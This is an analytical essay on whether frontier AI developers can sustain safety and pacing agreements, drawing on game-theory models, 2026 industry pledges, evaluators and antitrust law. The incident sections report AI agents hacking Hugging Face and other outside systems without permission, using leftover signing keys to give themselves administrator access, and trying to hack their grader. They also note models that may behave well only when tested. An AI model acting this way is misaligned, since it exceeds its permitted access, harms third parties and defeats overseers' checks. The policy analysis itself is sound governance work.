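The threshold for δ is 0.67 for three companies and 0.83 for six, so with a δ of 0.75, three companies could keep the agreement and six could not. The difference matters because three developers are planning the standards body for frontier AI, while six companies signed the White House accord.

This model probably exaggerates the effect for AI, because customers would not all move to a faster developer overnight. But size also affects trust. If a single defector is enough to create the danger, each member needs all the others to cooperate. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that each of the others will cooperate, and their choices are independent. It can then be 81% sure of two others together, but 59% sure of five. In the stag hunt above, a developer had to be two-thirds sure, so this level of trust would be enough in a group of three but not in a group of six.

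A potential entrant can make an agreement as hard to keep as an additional member would. If a new competitor has a 50% chance of appearing each period and wiping out the profits, the threshold for two companies rises from 0.50 to 0.67, the same as for three companies. The two companies have less to lose from a price war when an entrant may wipe out their profits anyway.

Inequality within the group also makes an agreement harder to keep. Ivaldi and colleagues found that a company with more capacity than its partners gains more by cheating and has less to fear from their retaliation. Google, which supplies computing power to both OpenAI and Anthropic, would therefore be the hardest of the three to punish.

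Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also favour small groups, for a different reason. In their model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts spending toward speed and makes disaster more likely. Above a critical number of companies, they all race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks). The model supports consolidation only among companies that choose between speed and safety in this way, so a single company that didn't care about safety would be no improvement.

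### When someone might win for good

In a repeated game, a developer that cheats still has to deal with its rivals afterwards. Many people in AI doubt that this would hold for AI developers, because they expect self-improving AI to give one developer a permanent lead.

Take the same payoffs and let δ = 0.8. Cooperation is worth 4 / 0.2 = 20, and defection is worth 7 + (0.8 × 2) / 0.2 = 15. The agreement has 5 units to spare. Now suppose that defection also brings a chance q of a decisive prize worth W, and raises the probability of a shared disaster costing L by r. Defection is then worth 15 + qW − rL, and the agreement breaks once

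qW − rL > 5

If the prize is worth 100 units and cheating brings a 10% chance of winning it, the expected gain from cheating is 10 units. For the agreement to survive, the added risk of disaster must reduce that gain by at least 5 units. If a disaster would mean a loss of 500 units, cheating would have to raise its probability by at least one percentage point.

A developer that thinks its own safety methods are excellent will estimate r to be near zero. It may then cheat while believing that everyone else's haste is dangerous. So whether the agreement holds depends on the most confident member's estimate of r, not the average estimate.

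*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a similar test for agreements between states. The most stable agreement is the one that least increases the first defector's chance of winning, and any agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe. This favours agreeing early. A three-month head start gains a defector little if the members stop while self-improving AI is still several years away, but it could be enough to win if they stop when that AI is three months away.

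### A model of pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models repeated dealings between two companies that face a shared disaster. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means advancing together exactly as fast as safety research does.

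Whether two companies race or pace depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead. At low risk, companies that start level can't sustain pacing, because each does better by racing, whatever the other does. At high risk, constant racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are each an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt.

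Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them. Pacing becomes possible when the effective rate of disaster reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and universal racing stops being an equilibrium above (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half speed, these two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to 90% of full speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

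Better safety research makes an agreement easier to keep because the companies give up less by waiting for the research. A constant disaster rate of 0.3 would make pacing impossible in the first case and guarantee that it was possible in the second.

Pacing is harder to sustain when cheating is detected late. If the companies see each other's progress only when they release a model, a company that cheats can gain a lead equal to the delay multiplied by (1 − g). With safety research at half speed and a six-month delay, that lead is three months of full-speed progress, and the rival can't close it because the cheater also continues at full speed. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh see this as an argument for embedded evaluators, who could report progress before release.

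In the model, companies care only about profit, so real executives who also feared for the public would find pacing easier. But the modeled companies also agree on how dangerous the technology is, unlike real ones. If one developer estimated the risk at 0.3 and another at 1.2, they would disagree about which game they were playing.

### When knowing more makes things worse

More information has helped cooperation so far, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) concludes that it can hurt it. In the paper's model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

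The teams also differ from mere business rivals in how much they mind losing. At full enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At zero enmity, a team doesn't care who wins. Setting μ = 2 in Armstrong and colleagues' formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
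| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Disaster is least likely when the teams know nothing about capabilities, even their own. A team that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Without that knowledge, it has to choose a level of safety that makes sense on average. Private information is not always safer than full information, because full information can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little.

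Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that information about rivals' capabilities can make a race between states safer or more dangerous. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, and accurate information can correct this. A state that learns it is far behind may give up. But two states that learn they are close may cut safety drastically. On balance, public information was less dangerous than private information unless the race was highly decisive, meaning that a small lead made victory much more likely.

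Much of the conflict with Stigler, Green and Porter comes from what the players learn and when. In a cartel, a company learns that another has cheated and can punish it the next month, which makes cheating less profitable as long as the game continues. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams learn who is ahead before choosing their level of safety once, so they can work out how much safety they have to sacrifice to win but can't punish anyone afterwards.

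In practice, it is hard to monitor compliance without also collecting information about who is ahead. An evaluator who checks whether OpenAI is keeping to a limit will learn how capable its unreleased models are. The evaluator could tell Anthropic and Google only whether OpenAI has complied, and keep the rest confidential. They would then know enough to punish a violation, and the evaluator would not have to disclose who is ahead.

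Even faster news about rivals' conduct can undermine cooperation. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that suspect each other of being unwilling to stop, whatever the danger. They could all stop on an agreed date. But if news travels fast, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the others have stopped, and then no one stops. In one numerical example with very little trust, cooperation breaks down when the average time to detect a stop falls below about 2.3 units of time. Cooperation becomes possible again only at about 0.6 units, when detection is so fast that a company can safely stop first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where a large one would help. However, stopping is permanent in this model, which makes stopping first riskier than it would be for a developer that could resume after a month.

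### The dangerous position is just behind

Rivals also differ in how they respond to falling behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very far behind, the laggard holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners on safety because it sees no other way to win, and the danger falls if it catches up.

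In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a close second always puts pressure on the leader. The results differ because the states in Stafford and colleagues' model can wait and learn. A state that draws level has a fair chance of winning later with a safer version, so it has less need to gamble.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the concern about laggards, as it found that players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. In each round, the unsafe choice earned more points whatever the other player did. Over the whole race, two players who were always safe could expect 59 points. Two who were always unsafe could expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster at the end, so they did worse if the risk of disaster was above about 13%. Players who looked only at the next round could easily miss this. A game for points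 is weak evidence about how a company with billions of dollars at stake would behave, but three developers are overtaking each other every few weeks, so two of them are always in the position of a player who has just fallen behind.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the danger, because states that had avoided a risky version of a technology may decide to use it once it becomes somewhat safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, safety research helps because the companies wait for it. So new safety methods are more likely to reduce risk if an agreement already limits how far developers may go with them.

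The leader could also offer the laggard something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Neither side needs an outside enforcer, but when the rewards for being first are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap between them.

### Conditions to check

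A safety agreement among frontier developers is more likely to hold if:

1. **Each member fears for itself.** The expected loss from a disaster is larger than the gain from getting ahead, in the estimate of the least worried member. A developer that gives up revenue to reduce a danger, without waiting for the others, is good evidence of this.
2. **Inspectors find violations before they pay off.** A developer could test this by staging a secret training run and timing how long the inspectors take to discover it.
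3. **Inspectors can tell cheating from a breakthrough.** They would need records of how much computing power went into a model as well as its test scores.
4. **The punishment hits the cheat and little else.** The members should have written it down in advance, and they should have used it at least once for a small violation.
5. **Nobody expects to win for good soon.** Internal forecasts of a permanent lead within a year or two would be a warning sign.
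6. **The group is small, its members are similar in strength, and outsiders are well behind.** Shares of computing power and the lag of the best outside model, in months, are the figures to watch.

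## What have the leading developers agreed, and what holds them to it?

By early December 2026 the leading developers had signed one joint accord, were planning a standards body, and had begun to propose limits on how fast they develop AI. A developer could still break any of these promises without a stated penalty. Whether the promises last will depend on how soon others would notice a breach, who could punish it, whether the developers measure progress the same way, and who has signed.

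### Pledges before 2026

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 and invited other developers to join. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, said it was vital for AI companies to "align on common ground", according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). The Forum gave members a place to compare safety practices but set no limits on what they could do.

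In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish how they planned to measure the risks of their frontier models, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had published such plans by early 2025. It is harder to know whether any company has kept the second promise, because each decides for itself when a risk is too great.

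China's Zhipu AI signed the Seoul pledge, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, but neither of the joint efforts of 2026 includes a Chinese developer. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, is one of the six companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model took part, and the research model was the main driver of the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a separate test run, another unreleased model found digital signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and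 used them to give itself administrator access.

OpenAI's investigation found evidence that its own training may have encouraged this. During one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack.

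Other developers also had similar problems. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test, and Meta disclosed an incident too, as Mascellino noted. These incidents make it easier for rivals to see the danger as shared. In Amodei's view, every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

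But the incident injured nobody and did little economic damage, some of which fell on people outside the industry. A developer that judges the risk by its own losses so far has little reason to slow down much.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI for its help with the investigation but drew a different lesson from Amodei's. He said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for broad access to AI for defenders everywhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An agreement among three or six developers would involve more than a single company, but they could still work in secret.

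*Pacing the Frontier*, a petition by employees of AI companies, appeared a week after the disclosure. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", in the words of Fortune (2026). They could sign without agreeing that a slowdown was already necessary.

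### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei argued that the time had come for a pause. When others first proposed one in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that year were too weak to show the failures that researchers needed to study, and Amodei compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In Amodei's view, current models do show those failures, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

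Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And in the Hugging Face incident, agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that graded them.

The essay proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits them. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for its rivals, and asked governments to require the same of them.
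2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because antitrust law may stand in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all supported the call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the warnings irresponsible, and President Trump dismissed them as "hoaxes". On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, as Stan reported. The executives' support is encouraging, but their companies may still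 not slow down. Admitting embedded evaluators is a more useful sign of commitment, because it makes a company's cheating easier to discover.

### What embedded evaluators can check

Amodei named METR, a research group that tests AI systems and investigated the Hugging Face incident, as the kind of organisation that could supply evaluators. The evaluators would verify commitments, report incidents and help assess the whole training process as well as the finished model. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators.

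If a developer promises not to start a large training run before January, an evaluator with an employee's access can check this by looking up which jobs ran on which chips, reading the internal schedule and questioning the engineers. The evaluator can also check whether the safety tests took place before a release, and whether the company's published list of incidents matches its internal records.

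Evaluators would find it harder to detect a training run that a company deliberately keeps off the systems it shows them. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their chips, so an evaluator could look for such a run by comparing their records with those of their suppliers. Google mostly uses its own data centres, so no independent provider could confirm its figures.

Evaluators also cannot guarantee that a model is safe. Researchers have reason to doubt a good grade when agents try to hack their grader, and a model may behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

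Evaluators also cannot make a company act on their warnings. The warning signs at OpenAI appeared weeks before the attack, so an embedded evaluator might well have seen them. But members of OpenAI's staff had already raised concerns, and that did not prevent the attack. Executives can ignore an evaluator's advice too, though doing so is riskier if the evaluator can tell regulators, rivals or the public.

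When only Anthropic admits evaluators, Google and OpenAI can learn that it is keeping its promises, but it learns nothing about theirs. Anthropic can tolerate this for a promise about testing, but it would be a serious weakness in a long slowdown.

### A standards body with no stated penalties

The plan for a common standards body predates the Hugging Face disclosure. On 14 July Hassabis proposed that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before their public release. The industry would provide most of the money, enough to attract excellent researchers and pay for large-scale testing. Altman and Musk praised the idea, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

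OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a proposed organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They have modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

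Common tests would make it easier to compare models from different developers, which is hard when each developer runs its own. A common rule for reporting incidents would make it clearer when a company had concealed something. Certification could stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor, provided they did not control the certifier.

The Authority's enforcement powers remain unspecified. FINRA can expel a brokerage firm, and expulsion hurts because American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong. Nobody needs the Authority's permission to train or sell a model, so an expelled developer could carry on without following the rules. Expulsion would embarrass the developer and might worry its customers.

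Federal oversight might have solved this problem, but the companies' plan for it stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The three companies could still set penalties by private contract, such as requiring a member that cheats to forfeit a deposit.

Another weakness is that the planning group includes the three developers that have led recent rankings but not Meta, xAI, Microsoft or the Canadian developer Cohere. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them, so a body that wants Cohere's cooperation will need to involve it in writing the rules.

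### The White House Accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Huang, who had criticised the warnings two weeks earlier, described developers as "moving together as one".

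The text is two pages long, including the signatures, and also bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quoted its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
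2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The wording leaves each company a good deal of discretion. Auditors are to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", but each company decides what it intends, so a company could pass with a weak control that works as designed. The signatories also declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which gives none of them a right to inspect or penalise another.

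None of the four layers limits how fast a developer may advance. A company can comply by hiring staff and auditors, which costs little compared with its spending on chips. A company would therefore gain little by breaking the Accord, which makes it easier to keep than an agreement on pacing. For the same reason, years of perfect compliance would give outsiders almost no evidence about whether the same companies could keep an agreement to slow down.

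On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set a deadline of 31 December for each company to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards for the controls. The commitment on board committees is softer, as they "will aim" to meet by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

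Auditors will therefore arrive a month before the minimum standards they might use. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they also have no deadline for finishing. The December dates are still an improvement on September, when the Accord had none, because anyone can now check on New Year's Day whether a company has named its auditor.

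Amazon and Microsoft, which together own about 30% of the world's AI computing power, did not sign the Accord. Nvidia did, which could be important because it is the main supplier of AI chips and could delay deliveries to any developer that broke the agreement. But the Accord does not give Nvidia this role, and Nvidia would lose sales by taking it on.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, welcomed the Accord as a path toward self-regulation but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, was less satisfied, arguing that the risks would fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself.

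### Who could punish a developer now?

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open turning the measures into law. But Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and Congress is deadlocked, so Amodei's November outline for a law on pacing now has no clear way to become law.

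The American government can act without a new law. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market, a heavier penalty than any the Standards Authority has proposed. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, called this use of export controls unprecedented. The government then worked with Anthropic to improve the models' security before they returned, according to Fortune (2026).

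But the government was responding to the models' hacking abilities, and Anthropic hadn't broken a promise to its rivals. Punishment can hold an agreement together only if developers know in advance what will trigger it. In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". When rules are secret, developers can't be sure what would violate them or tell whether a rival has done so.

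Courts could also penalise developers whose agents cause harm. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit in California over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI violated a state law against computer fraud, and they reject the defence that the agents acted on their own. If they win, every developer will have a financial reason to contain its agents, whether or not it has signed an agreement. But a lawsuit needs a victim, and a secret training run that breaks a pacing agreement may not harm anyone until much later.

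### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller experiments would continue.

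Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The delay slows the process in which each model helps build the next, although researchers can still use the previous model.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of six weeks.

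The effect is probably so small partly because other developers have not stopped. A company that delays alone can lose a lot of time while giving everyone else very little extra. In a hypothetical example, three companies would reach a dangerous capability after 50, 51 and 52 weeks. If only the leader waits six weeks, the capability arrives just one week later, because the second company reaches it after 51. If all three wait six weeks, it arrives six weeks later.

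The delay may matter more as a signal, since Anthropic could lose first place by waiting six weeks. Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

But outsiders can't see what Anthropic would have done otherwise. If it needed several of those weeks anyway to prepare its data or secure its chips, it gave up less than it appears. Embedded evaluators could find out by comparing the announcement with the earlier schedule.

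### OpenAI's limit, measured by perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

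A language model reads text as a series of tokens and gives a probability to every possible next one. If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its perplexity over N tokens is:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Suppose the model gave four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. The model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

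The measure is attractive for a safety agreement because it is easy to calculate and an inspector can apply it during training, long before a release. It also applies whether a model improved because the developer used more chips or found a better method, so inspectors would not have to tell cheating from an honest breakthrough.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

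A developer can game a perplexity score by changing the model's tokens. For example, a model that reads two characters at a time might have a perplexity of 4. A version that reads four at a time and predicts the same text equally well would have a perplexity of 4² = 16, so it would look much weaker despite being just as capable. Inspectors can correct for this by calculating perplexity per character, which is 2 for both versions.

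Reinforcement learning is a harder problem. In this later stage of training, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks such as repairing a program. The model can become a much better programmer or hacker without getting better at predicting ordinary text. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its model without breaking the rule. A text-prediction score can miss abilities like those of the OpenAI agents that learned to exploit their environment.

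A combined rule would be harder to evade. It could limit perplexity and the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and add tests of dangerous skills on tasks the developer has not seen. But it would also give members more to disagree about. Anthropic emphasises evaluators and speed limits on AI that builds its successors, while OpenAI wants thresholds of ability. A developer could break one company's rule while keeping the other's, so each company could believe that it was cooperating and the other was not.

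### How much weight can the promises bear?

The hopeful interpretation rests on steps these companies took voluntarily. Anthropic let in evaluators, delayed a training run and restricted its releases. Its main rival proposed limits on its own future models, and Anthropic responded within four days by publishing figures on a measure it disliked. People who expect only a prisoner's dilemma would not have predicted these steps.

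Amodei believes that competition can spread such behaviour. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. Once a few people have done so, Amodei wrote, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top" works best when the company setting the example is also the leader, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The spread of outside checks fits Amodei's account, since six companies accepted auditors 17 days after the September essay. But the idea of outside checks was already popular in July, so the essay can't be the only cause.

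Sceptics can point to other motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its AI, so it had commercial reasons to look careful. OpenAI had faced a lawsuit and an embarrassing investigation. Such motives don't make the measures worthless, but the motives may weaken once the share sale is over and the public has forgotten the incident.

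The stronger objection is that the more demanding promises, the delay and the restrictions on releases, bind only Anthropic, which can end them whenever it likes. Six companies have accepted the Accord, but it requires little of them. No rival has yet tied its own speed to Anthropic's in a way that outsiders can check.

The Accord will probably hold for a while, but there is little evidence of a durable agreement on pacing. That evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI or Google delayed a comparable training run and let evaluators confirm the delay. Anthropic's delay could end as early as January, so its rivals may have only a few weeks to match it while it is still in effect.

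## Do joint safety rules protect the public or the incumbents?

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to hold back their next models for six months, researchers would gain time to fix dangerous flaws. The companies would also save the cost of racing each other, and their customers would wait half a year for a better product. The agreement would be both a safety measure and a restraint of trade, and its text would not show which effect the companies wanted more.

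American carmakers gave regulators a reason to be wary of joint safety rules. In the 1950s they began working together on pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had used the joint programme to delay the controls, and they settled without admitting the allegation.

### How antitrust law treats agreements between rivals

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) analyzes how a court might apply it to AI developers.

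A court applying Section 1 must first find an agreement. Anthropic's six-week delay raises no problem because the company slowed down alone.

If there is an agreement, the court applies one of two tests. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning the court condemns them without considering any justification. Price-fixing is the classic example, and agreements to limit output usually fall under the same rule because they are so likely to harm customers. The court judges most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts usually apply this more lenient test to exchanges of information, but these become risky when a few large companies tell each other their prices, costs or production plans.

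Even under the rule of reason, courts may not count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers would likewise struggle to argue that competition is too dangerous, though they could still argue that joint testing gives customers a better product.

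A private plaintiff that wins can collect three times the damage it suffered. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government has decided not to.

Congress has relaxed these rules for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), courts must judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason, and a plaintiff may recover only its actual damages. According to Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), the act's definition of a joint venture is broad enough to cover well-drafted safety research, including testing prototypes and exchanging results. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output.

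### Threat reports, common tests and a joint pause

Sharing reports of threats is the easiest to defend. To stop distillation, for example, developers could exchange the network addresses of suspicious accounts and descriptions of their behaviour without revealing anything about prices or release dates. Reports about a company's own models are harder to defend. If a developer warns that a model in training has learned to escape its test environment, rivals also learn that the model exists and roughly what it can do.

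Companies say that even simple information sharing makes their lawyers nervous. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it at all. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this testimony to support an antitrust exemption. Its writers helped develop the proposal, so they are not neutral, but they concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating.

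The law has not stopped all cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of the exercise. Ordinary commercial secrecy would explain their absence just as well.

Courts would probably also judge common tests under the rule of reason, provided that each developer can still decide what to build and when to release it. The danger is that the developers who write a test could use it to exclude competitors. In 1980 an American association was due to vote on approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, in its electrical code. Makers of steel conduit recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote no, officially on safety grounds, and they won by four votes. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust law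 in *Allied Tube* (1988). The planned Standards Authority could face a similar case if its three founders wrote a test that Cohere or Meta could not pass for reasons unrelated to safety.

A joint pause is much harder to defend because it limits output by design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until somebody has found a remedy. The legal risk depends on how firmly they commit themselves:

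- If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, the risk is low, but so is the chance that all of them will.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, they have a better defence. One company's failed test would still reduce another's output.
- If they sign a formal agreement with each other, a court may find it illegal per se.

Written commitments, inspections and penalties make an agreement between developers stable, but in an antitrust case they would also prove that the agreement existed and what its terms were. A deposit that a developer forfeits for training too fast would be especially hard to explain to a court.

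A law could remove the conflict. If Congress required every developer to stop at a certain threshold, those that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other. Companies may also lobby together for such a law without violating the Sherman Act, even if it would hurt their competitors.

### Ways to give cooperation a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects specified conduct from legal action. Felstead proposes several, and the most ambitious would amend the NCRPA to allow developers to limit output when doing so demonstrably reduces a risk. A pause would need a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and the process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review.

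Another proposal would copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange certain information about cyber threats. That protection may soon lapse, because a stopgap measure keeps it in force only until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

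The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also act without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on a replacement, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University. New guidelines could specify when the rule of reason would apply to a pause, but they would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Developers can already ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but an answer often takes months.

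Cybersecurity shows how slow the full process can be. The agencies issued reassuring guidance in April 2014, and the law followed 20 months later. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow 32-fold in 20 months.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is the bill closest to these proposals. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It covers six kinds of risk, including theft or distillation by a hostile state, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that dangerously improves itself.

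The bill would create two exemptions, the first of which would let companies share information and assistance on these risks. Under the second, they could agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if they first told the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. The second exemption would cover most of what Amodei means by pacing. It would also let several developers agree to give the government 90 days with a new model before release, rather than the 30 days in the current voluntary review.

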